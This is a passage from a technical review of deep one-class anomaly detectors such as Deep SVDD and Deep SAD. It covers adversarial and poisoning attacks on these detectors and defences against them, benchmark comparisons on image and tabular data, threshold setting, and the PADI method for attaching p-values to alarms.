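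The "before" figures may be unreliable. Those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are identical to the 2018 averages, so Mirzaei and colleagues may have copied them, while the attacked figures must come from networks they had available. The "before" figure for Fashion-MNIST, 94.5%, is at least five points higher than the other Deep SVDD results discussed earlier. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall to below 10%.

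Attackers who don't have the detector can prepare their changes on a substitute. When Lo and colleagues used a different reconstruction-based detector as the substitute, the AUC of their target autoencoder fell only to 79.0% on MNIST, but to 56.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 22.7% on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps on some data but is not a dependable defence.

Neither group tested Deep SAD with altered inputs. Like Deep SVDD, it scores an input by its distance from the centre c, so the argument about the slope applies to it too. Training with labelled anomalies moves certain inputs away from the centre, but it does not make the network resist small changes to them.

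### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each step, it looks for the small change to each training input that raises the loss most, and then updates the network on the altered input. With ε for the largest allowed change to a pixel, the objective is

minimise over W the average of max L(x + δ; W), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size.

One-class detectors train only on normal data, so only normal images can be altered for training. Training on these altered images can prevent false alarms, but it gives the network no examples of anomalies altered to look normal. In tests by Lo and colleagues, this training alone raised the autoencoder's AUC under attack from 5.1% to 35.7% on MNIST and from 3.4% to 14.5% on CIFAR-10, still below the 50% expected by chance.

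Mirzaei and colleagues generate anomalies by heavily distorting normal images, for example by rotating them, erasing parts or shuffling pieces. Some distorted images may still look normal, as a rotated screw does. To filter these out, they train a classifier to recognise which distortion was applied to an image, then fit a density to the classifier's features for normal images. They keep a distorted image only if its density is lower than that of about 95% of the normal training images.

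The main network then learns to give an image and its slightly altered copies similar features, and to separate each image from its heavily distorted version. A standard contrastive loss pushes all different images apart, including pairs of normal ones, but this loss puts extra weight on separating normal images from generated anomalies. The anomaly score depends on an image's similarity to the closest training image, so the method uses no single centre.

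This method averaged 84.1% on unaltered images and 65.8% under attack over the same ten datasets. With ordinary training instead of adversarial training, it reached 90.7% on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered that score by 6.6 points. The generated anomalies were essential for detecting defects. Without them, the AUC on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% to 57.6% before the attack and from 75.1% to 10.8% after it.

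In some tests, the AUC rose under attack, from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpets and from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST. Attackers can always leave an image unchanged, so the best possible attack cannot raise the AUC. The attack must have missed the most harmful changes in these cases, and it may have missed some elsewhere too. Testing with several kinds of attack reduces this risk, but not every standard attack suits an anomaly detector. *RODEO* (2025) points out that part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, needs a model with at least three outputs, while an anomaly detector has a single score.

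Another approach takes less computation because it starts from a network already adversarially trained on other images. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) takes its features from such a network and scores an input by its distance to the nearest normal examples. This works better on small images than on large ones. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, it kept an AUC of 56.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 27.4% on ImageNet.

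### Cleaning the latent features

Lo and colleagues instead remove the effects of an attack inside an autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into a small grid with a vector at each position. Their method replaces each vector with a multiple of one learned direction, which leaves a single number per position. It then approximates this grid of numbers as a weighted sum of eight learned patterns. The direction and patterns come from the training data and stay fixed afterwards, so an attacker can influence the reconstruction only by changing the eight weights in that sum.

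The decoder then produces something like a normal image whatever the input was, so an anomaly still differs from its reconstruction even after an attacker has altered it. Combined with adversarial training, this defence raised the AUC under attack to 70.6% on MNIST, 61.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 24.6% on CIFAR-10. Two further attacks designed with knowledge of the defence were no more effective than the original one.

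The defence raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.9 to 2.7 points on these three datasets but lowered it by 2.9 points on MVTec AD and 2.5 on surveillance video. It made the autoencoder about 13% slower, while some competing defences made it about 80% slower.

The method would be hard to transfer to Deep SVDD, which does not compare its features with the original image. Replacing an anomaly's features with combinations typical of normal data would probably move it closer to the center c.

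Another defence uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that this defence had the highest AUC under attack in 14 of the 15 MVTec AD categories, with changes of up to 2/255. It also had the highest AUC on unaltered images in every category, but it was compared with detectors that had their own defences, which may have lowered their accuracy.

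### Limiting how fast the score can change

Adversarial training can only be tested against known attacks, whereas limiting the network's sensitivity gives a guarantee. If a change of length ε in the input never moves the output by more than Lε, an anomaly whose output lies more than R + Lε from c will stay outside the sphere of radius R around c after any such change.

Small changes to many pixels add up, which weakens the guarantee for images. Changing 3,072 pixel values by 4/255 each gives a total change with a Euclidean length of 0.87, so with L = 1 the guarantee covers only anomalies at least that far beyond the boundary. Deep SVDD could also satisfy any limit L by shrinking all its outputs towards c, but the radius would shrink too, so anomalies would be no harder to disguise.

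*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the scale of the score by training a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 to estimate the distance from an input to the boundary of the normal data. An anomaly with a score of 2 then needs a change of length at least 2 to reach a score of zero. Deep SVDD's results in the paper were also very sensitive to the network's architecture, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact size of its drop in performance under attack.

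Mirzaei and colleagues tested several of these defences under the same attack as Deep SVDD. Each cell gives the AUC before and after the attack:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, no defence | 94.8% / 8.2% | 64.8% / 8.7% | 67.3% / 4.1% |
| Limited sensitivity | 96.1% / 68.9% | 58.7% / 31.3% | 64.5% / 29.7% |
| Cleaned latent features | 97.8% / 83.1% | 58.3% / 33.2% | 65.8% / 34.3% |
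| Robust pretrained features | 99.0% / 91.2% | 89.7% / 56.0% | 80.4% / 39.7% |
| Generated anomalies | 92.8% / 96.4% | 83.7% / 62.3% | 84.1% / 65.8% |

The defended detectors also differ from Deep SVDD in their networks, features and scores, so the table doesn't show how much any of these defences would help Deep SVDD.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also tamper with training, which security researchers call poisoning. Anomalies can get into the training data by accident, but an attacker can choose the examples that do the most damage.

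*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple detector that accepts inputs within a given radius of the mean and keeps updating the mean with the inputs it accepts. An attacker who repeatedly sends acceptable inputs from one side can drag the mean in that direction until a real attack falls within the radius.

If the detector starts with n examples and keeps all its data, i poisoned inputs can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the detector keeps a window of constant size n, they can move the centre by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 poisoned inputs in the first case but only 3,000 in the second. Discarding old data helps a detector follow real changes, but it also makes poisoning much easier.

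Attackers rarely control all the data. If they supply a share ν of it and the detector keeps accepting the normal inputs, the average shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii (about 0.05 for ν = 5%), however long the attack lasts. In tests on recorded web traffic, Kloft and Laskov calculated that attackers would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of 20 kinds of attack they wanted to hide. In a simulation of one kind with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

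Moving the centre also makes the detector reject more normal inputs. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend checking the false positive rate and suspending updates if it rises too far. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was practical.

These bounds do not carry over to Deep SVDD, which Kloft later co-authored. Its centre stays fixed after training begins, so poisoned inputs cannot move it. But if a user retrains the network on new data, poisoned inputs can change the weights, and the analysis does not limit how far this moves the boundary in input space.

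The risk is greater if someone else trains the detector. A malicious provider can build in a backdoor that makes the network accept anomalies carrying a particular mark or pattern. Cheng and Yuan (2024), in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, built such a backdoor into Deep SVDD for computer logs. On ordinary test data from one dataset, the F1 score was 95.2% with the backdoor and 93.9% without it. On another dataset, the score was almost unchanged. A user who tested the detector only on ordinary data would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

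In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) found the same weakness in Deep SAD. When the attacker controlled the training, the detector accepted most marked anomalies on all three image collections tested. Adding marked images to the training data without changing the training procedure was much less effective. The backdoor lowered the AUC on ordinary data by 1.4 points on MNIST but 10 points on CIFAR-10, so comparing the detector with one trained independently on the same data could sometimes reveal the backdoor. Adjusting the threshold did not remove it without making the detector less useful on ordinary data.

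## How accurate are the methods, and what does a threshold guarantee?

Deep SVDD beat kernel methods on handwritten digits in the 2018 experiments and roughly matched them on small photographs. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports a 2019 rerun of these one-against-nine tests in which the order changed. The table gives average AUCs for detectors that trained only on normal images:

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
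|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.8% | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| One-class SVM on raw pixels | 96.0% | 92.8% | 62.0% |
| One-class SVM on autoencoder features | 96.3% | 91.2% | 63.8% |
| Kernel density estimation on raw pixels | 95.0% | 92.0% | 59.9% |
| Isolation forest on raw pixels | 85.4% | 91.6% | 60.0% |
| Autoencoder | 92.9% | 90.2% | 56.2% |

The one-class SVM had an unfair advantage, as the paper acknowledges. For each of five values of ν, the researchers tried ten kernel bandwidths and kept the one with the highest AUC on a tenth of the test set. They reported the best of the five final results. A user without labelled anomalies couldn't choose settings this way. Deep SVDD had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because its figures are the better of the soft-boundary and one-class results.

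Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kernel density estimation beat Deep SVDD by 2.2 points on MNIST and 2.8 on Fashion-MNIST, even though the experimenters chose its bandwidth by cross-validated likelihood, which requires no anomalies. Digits and clothes are centred on a plain background, so comparing these images pixel by pixel works well. On CIFAR-10, the one-class SVM on raw pixels led by only 1.1 points, which tuning could easily explain.

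Detectors with pretrained features do far better on photographs. The pretrained network that Reiss and colleagues used reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 before any training on the normal class, almost 29 points above the best method in the table.

### Results on tabular data

The same paper compared the methods on six standard tabular datasets. For SSAD and Deep SAD, labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training data, and the other methods trained without labels. These are the average AUCs over ten runs:

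| Dataset | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | SSAD | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 84.5% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| Cardio | 98.5% | 94.3% | 84.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Satellite | 95.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 96.2% | 91.5% |
| Satimage-2 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Shuttle | 99.4% | 98.2% | 86.3% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Thyroid | 98.3% | 75.2% | 72.0% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

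Deep SVDD trailed the one-class SVM on all six datasets, by 13 points on average and by 26 on Thyroid. It also trailed the autoencoder on five of the six, even though its training starts from an autoencoder. Pulling the data towards a centre may have made the features less useful, but Deep SVDD and the autoencoder also compute their scores differently.

With labels, Deep SAD closed most of the gap. It scored slightly higher than the one-class SVM on Satimage-2 and Thyroid and came within four points of it on three other datasets. But with the same labels, SSAD beat Deep SAD on four datasets and tied on one.

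The researchers again tuned both kernel methods on a tenth of the test data. For Arrhythmia, that is about 18 inputs, two or three of them anomalies, so the labels could guide the tuning only roughly. Benchmarks in which every method gets the same amount of tuning give a fairer comparison.

### Deep SVDD in independent benchmarks

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets, using default settings throughout. Forty-seven of the datasets are tabular, and the other ten contain features that pretrained networks extracted from images or text. None of the 14 unsupervised detectors was statistically better than all the others, but Deep SVDD was "surprisingly worse than shallow methods". Han and colleagues suggested that deep detectors have more settings and are harder to tune without labels.

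Later experiments on the same datasets make this explanation less convincing. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) used one configuration per method, chosen to give the highest average AUC across the 47 tabular datasets. Deep SVDD averaged an AUC of 76.9%, ranking among the top two methods on 2% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 49%. Tuning it separately for each dataset might still help, but that would also require labels.

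Contamination could also have lowered Deep SVDD's accuracy in the 2022 benchmark, because the training data contained anomalies. Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, removed this problem by training only on normal data. They compared 12 detectors on ADBench and two much larger new collections. One collection has 690 real tables with anomalies such as fraud, failures and defects. The other has 756 datasets made from classification tasks by treating one class as normal. The table gives the average rank of six of the detectors by AUC, where 1 is best:

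| Detector | ADBench | All three collections |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.02 | 5.06 |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 5.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.05 | 5.41 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.04 | 6.17 |
| Deep SVDD | 9.81 | 6.34 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | 6.57 |

Nearest neighbours scores an input by its distance to the nearest training points, and the local outlier factor compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Ding and colleagues' OutFormer is a network pretrained on a wide variety of synthetic datasets. It takes the normal data as part of its input and scores new inputs without further training. TabPFN-OD adapts TabPFN, a similar network built for classification.

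Deep SVDD had the worst average rank of all 12 detectors on ADBench but came seventh on the three collections together, slightly ahead of the isolation forest. The isolation forest was slightly ahead on AUC rescaled to make datasets comparable, with 0.883 against 0.869. ADBench alone therefore makes Deep SVDD look worse than it is on a wider range of tables. A simple nearest-neighbour detector still beat it on both measures, and it needs no network training.

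It isn't clear why the rankings differ so much. Ding and colleagues note that many anomalies in ADBench resemble random Gaussian noise. Such noise moves an input away from its neighbours in many directions. Nearest-neighbour methods can detect this directly, but Deep SVDD may have learned to ignore some of those directions. *MacrOData* (2026) also found that nearest-neighbour methods and pretrained tabular networks ranked near the top, but it shares the collection of 690 tables, so it is not independent confirmation.

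The one-class SVM does not reliably come first either. On the 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, it ranked 12th of 17 methods in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026). Its average AUC was 73.0%, against 76.2% for an isolation forest, and it did not come first on any dataset. Its near-perfect results in the table of six datasets are probably partly due to tuning and clean training data.

Which detector works best also depends on the kind of anomaly. Han and colleagues generated four kinds artificially. The local outlier factor was best at finding points unusual only compared with their neighbours. Nearest neighbours was best for points scattered far from normal data and for points that broke the usual relationships between features. The one-class SVM was the best unsupervised method for clustered anomalies. These were the only kind on which most methods with labels beat the best unsupervised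 one, which makes sense because a few examples can represent a cluster well.

### Deep SAD against newer methods

With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods in the 2022 benchmark had a higher average AUC than the best unsupervised detector. Deep SAD's own results in a newer benchmark are less impressive. Yao and colleagues tested it on the 47 tabular datasets and measured AUCPR, leaving the unlabelled anomalies in the training data:

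| Share of anomalies labelled | Deep SAD | DevNet | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.379 | 0.555 | 0.521 | 0.528 |
| 10% | 0.568 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 0.770 |
| 50% | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| 100% | 0.813 | 0.722 | 0.883 | 0.900 |

DevNet is a network designed to detect anomalies with few labels, and CatBoost is a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, Deep SAD ranked tenth of 16 methods, and its score barely exceeded 0.365, the median for detectors that use no labels. With all the anomalies labelled, it ranked seventh. TabICLv2, a newer network of the same type as TabPFN, did even better than TabPFN, scoring 0.570 with the lowest share of anomalies labelled and 0.902 with the highest.

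The 98.6% that Deep SAD reached on Thyroid with "1% labels" is consistent with this, because the two studies define the label percentage differently. In the 2019 experiment, labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training set, which for Thyroid means about 22 labelled anomalies, and the unlabelled data contained no anomalies. In the newer benchmark, 1% of the anomalies are labelled. Thyroid has only 93 anomalies, so the detector would get about one label.

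Deep SAD did much better on surveillance video. Annotators often label a whole video as containing an incident without marking when it happens. Yao and colleagues gave that label to every segment of the video, so many normal segments counted as anomalies in training. With features from pretrained video networks, Deep SAD reached an average AUCPR of 0.453, the highest of 13 methods. The best method designed for this type of label scored 0.441, and an isolation forest scored 0.143. This fits Deep SAD's other results in the benchmark, where it improved a lot with more labels. At an AUCPR of 0.453, many alarms would still be false at most useful levels of recall.

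### Why a good AUC does not give a good threshold

The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including rates that no user would accept. Suppose detector A scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input. Detector B scores every anomaly above 90% of normal inputs but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 90%. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A detects 90% of the anomalies and detector B detects none.

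Even a detector with good recall at a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are anomalies, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%. Then 100,000 inputs contain 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal inputs. The detector finds 90 of the anomalies and wrongly flags 4,995 normal inputs, so only about 1.8% of the inputs it flags are anomalies. Perfect recall would raise this to about 2.0%. For half of the flagged inputs to be anomalies at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

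Test sets often hide this problem because they contain far more anomalies than real data. If 10% of the inputs were anomalies, the same detector with the same threshold would have a precision of 67%. A user who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate the detector's precision in practice.

### How users set thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold is to use a quantile of the training scores, such as the 95th percentile. This gives a 5% false positive rate on new data only if the training data contain no anomalies and new normal inputs score as low as the training inputs. New normal inputs often score higher.

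A user can set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate by scoring normal data that the network has not trained on. Suppose the user scores 999 such inputs and sets the threshold at the 50th-highest score. If a new normal input comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is 50/1,000, or 5%. This holds for any data distribution and any detector, however poor, as long as ties are negligible.

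The 5% is an average over all the sets of 999 inputs that the user might have drawn. With any one set, the actual false positive rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Setting a threshold for a very low rate takes much more data. With 999 inputs, even a threshold at the highest score gives an average rate of 0.1%, and that threshold depends on a single input. To estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard error one tenth as large, a user needs roughly 100,000 normal inputs.

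This approach does not guarantee any level of recall. A collapsed detector whose scores differ only by tiny random amounts could have a false positive rate of exactly 5% and a recall of 5%. The guarantee on the false positive rate also stops holding when the normal data change. The radar study that sets its threshold on a secondary dataset relies on that dataset having the same background conditions as the data being scored.

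A labelled validation set also lets the user estimate recall and choose the threshold that best balances false alarms against missed anomalies. This assumes that the validation anomalies resemble those that will occur later. If the user maximises F1 or precision, the share of anomalies in the validation set must also match the share in later data, or the user must correct for the difference. Recall estimates are imprecise when the set contains few anomalies. With 20 anomalies and a true recall of 90%, the standard error is almost seven percentage points.

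Labels can also be used to turn scores into estimated probabilities. Yao and colleagues did this for five other detectors by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores in a validation set. They measured how closely the estimated probabilities matched the actual share of anomalies. A detector can match that share closely without being useful. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, a detector that gives every input a probability of 0.1% matches the overall share perfectly but doesn't help find any anomalies.

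A cut-off can also come from how training proceeds, as in Masakuna and colleagues' data-cleaning method. The method assumes that the model learns most normal inputs in a similar way and anomalies differently.

If people check every alarm, as in the auditing simulation by Gronewald and colleagues, the threshold may be set according to how many alarms they can check. A threshold set this way controls the workload but not recall.

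### Attaching p-values to alarms

A threshold does not measure how strong the evidence is for a particular alarm. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, published in September 2026, introduces PADI, which computes a p-value for each alarm. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under the null hypothesis that the flagged input is normal. PADI works with Deep SVDD and Deep SAD without retraining them.

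An ordinary p-value doesn't account for the detector having already selected the input for being unusual. Suppose a detector measures one quantity z, which follows a standard Gaussian for normal inputs, and raises an alarm if |z| is above 1.96. It flags 5% of normal inputs. Every flagged input has an ordinary p-value below 0.05, so testing the alarms at the 5% level would confirm all of them, including the false ones.

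A valid test has to measure how unusual the input is among normal inputs that would also trigger an alarm. Statisticians call this approach selective inference. For z = 2.5, the ordinary p-value is about 0.012. Dividing it by the 5% probability of an alarm gives a corrected p-value of about 0.25, which is weak evidence. The corrected p-value is 0.05 or lower only when |z| is at least about 3.02.

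For a real detector, the calculation is harder because the alarm depends on a whole network. PADI computes the p-value as follows:

1. It averages several reference inputs known to be normal and adds up the absolute differences between this average and the flagged input, feature by feature. The total, T, measures how unusual the input is.
2. It keeps the sign of each difference fixed. T is then a weighted sum of the data, so it has a Gaussian distribution before any further conditions if the noise is Gaussian.
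3. It holds the rest of the data fixed and lets only T vary. This moves the flagged input along a straight line.
4. It finds every part of the line on which the signs stay the same and the detector would still raise an alarm.
5. It restricts the Gaussian to those parts. The p-value is the share of the remaining probability at values at least as extreme as the observed T.

The fourth step works because, as we saw with altered inputs, the score is quadratic along a straight line within each piece of a piecewise-linear network. The line crosses finitely many pieces, and solving a quadratic inequality on each one gives the exact intervals where the detector raises an alarm. Convolutions and max-pooling fit this structure, but the exact method does not cover networks with smooth activations such as GELU or standard attention layers.

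### What the p-values assume

PADI models every normal input as one shared signal plus Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix. In practice, the user estimates this matrix from a separate set of normal data. The reference inputs must be independent of that set, and the network, centre and threshold must be fixed beforehand.

These are strong assumptions. All the variety of normal data has to fit into one Gaussian cloud in the input space, which rules out separate clusters of normal data or a crescent-shaped region. If normal data had this form, a user could compute a p-value for every input from its Mahalanobis distance, without a neural network. The covariance matrix is also difficult to estimate for images, because even a patch of 30 by 30 pixels has a matrix with 405,450 distinct entries.

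The paper also tested PADI on synthetic data from three other distributions, and PADI's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%. One distribution was almost Gaussian, with a slight skew, and the other two had heavier tails. None had several clusters, so the test does not show whether the rate stays close to 5% when there are several kinds of normal data.

### How well the p-values work

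The main synthetic tests used five features and 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on normal training data. Testing with ordinary p-values confirmed far too many false alarms, while testing with PADI confirmed about 5% of them. Removing either the condition on the signs or the condition that the detector had raised an alarm made the p-values invalid.

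PADI also kept to about 5% on five real tabular datasets, including credit card fraud and breast cancer, and on patches from five of the 15 MVTec AD categories. The results for Deep SAD were similar. On all these datasets, PADI confirmed more real anomalies than a simpler valid method that considers only the piece of the network containing the observed input. The experiments did not compare PADI with just raising the detector's threshold.

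Fixing the signs can make PADI miss large anomalies. Suppose the D features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are many reference inputs. T can then fall by at most D times the smallest absolute difference before a sign changes, so the p-value depends heavily on the feature that differs least from the reference average.

For example, suppose a detector flags two inputs with five features each, and their p-values are computed without conditioning on the alarm. The first input differs from the average by 2 in every feature, and its p-value is about 0.00001. The second differs by 10 in one feature, 1 in three features and 0.2 in the last, and its p-value is about 0.07. The second input is more than twice as far from the average, but it is not significant at the 5% level. If one feature matched the average exactly, the p-value would be 1, however extreme the others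 were.

The paper's synthetic anomalies differed from normal data by the same expected amount in every feature, which is the most favourable pattern for this test. Many real anomalies deviate more in some features than in others. For example, a motor can overheat while its voltage stays almost exactly average.

### What a small p-value establishes

If the assumptions hold, testing at the 5% level confirms 5% of the false alarms. In the earlier example with 100,000 inputs, PADI would reduce the 4,995 false alarms to about 250. Even if it confirmed all 90 real anomalies, only 26% of the confirmed alarms would be real, because anomalies are so rare. Testing at the 5% level therefore does not mean that a confirmed alarm has a 95% chance of being real.

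Flagging 5% of normal inputs and then confirming 5% of those as anomalies leaves false alarms on 0.25% of normal inputs. A higher detector threshold, set on enough new normal data, could reach the same rate without p-values or the assumption of Gaussian noise. Which approach keeps more real anomalies depends on whether the anomalies stand out more in the input features or in the latent space.

A small p-value also does not show that a difference is meaningful. According to the paper, it measures a difference in the input features and is not "a universal probability of anomaly". A normal photograph taken in unusual light can differ a lot from the reference average, while an important defect can change only a few pixels. A large p-value does not show that an input is normal either, as the overheated motor example suggests.

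Testing many parts of one input adds false alarms. The MVTec AD experiment divided each image into 100 patches. If the detector flags 5% of normal patches and PADI confirms 5% of those, a flawless image has 0.25 confirmed false alarms on average. If the patches were independent, about 22% of flawless images would have at least one. A factory that rejected a product whenever any patch was significant would need a significance level much stricter than 5%.

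Computing the p-values is also slow. In one test with small image patches, scoring took 0.9 seconds and PADI 9.4 seconds on the same graphics processor. With a network of seven convolutional blocks instead of four, PADI took about 46 seconds. Checking all 5,085 alarms in the earlier example one after another would take about 13 hours at 9.4 seconds each.
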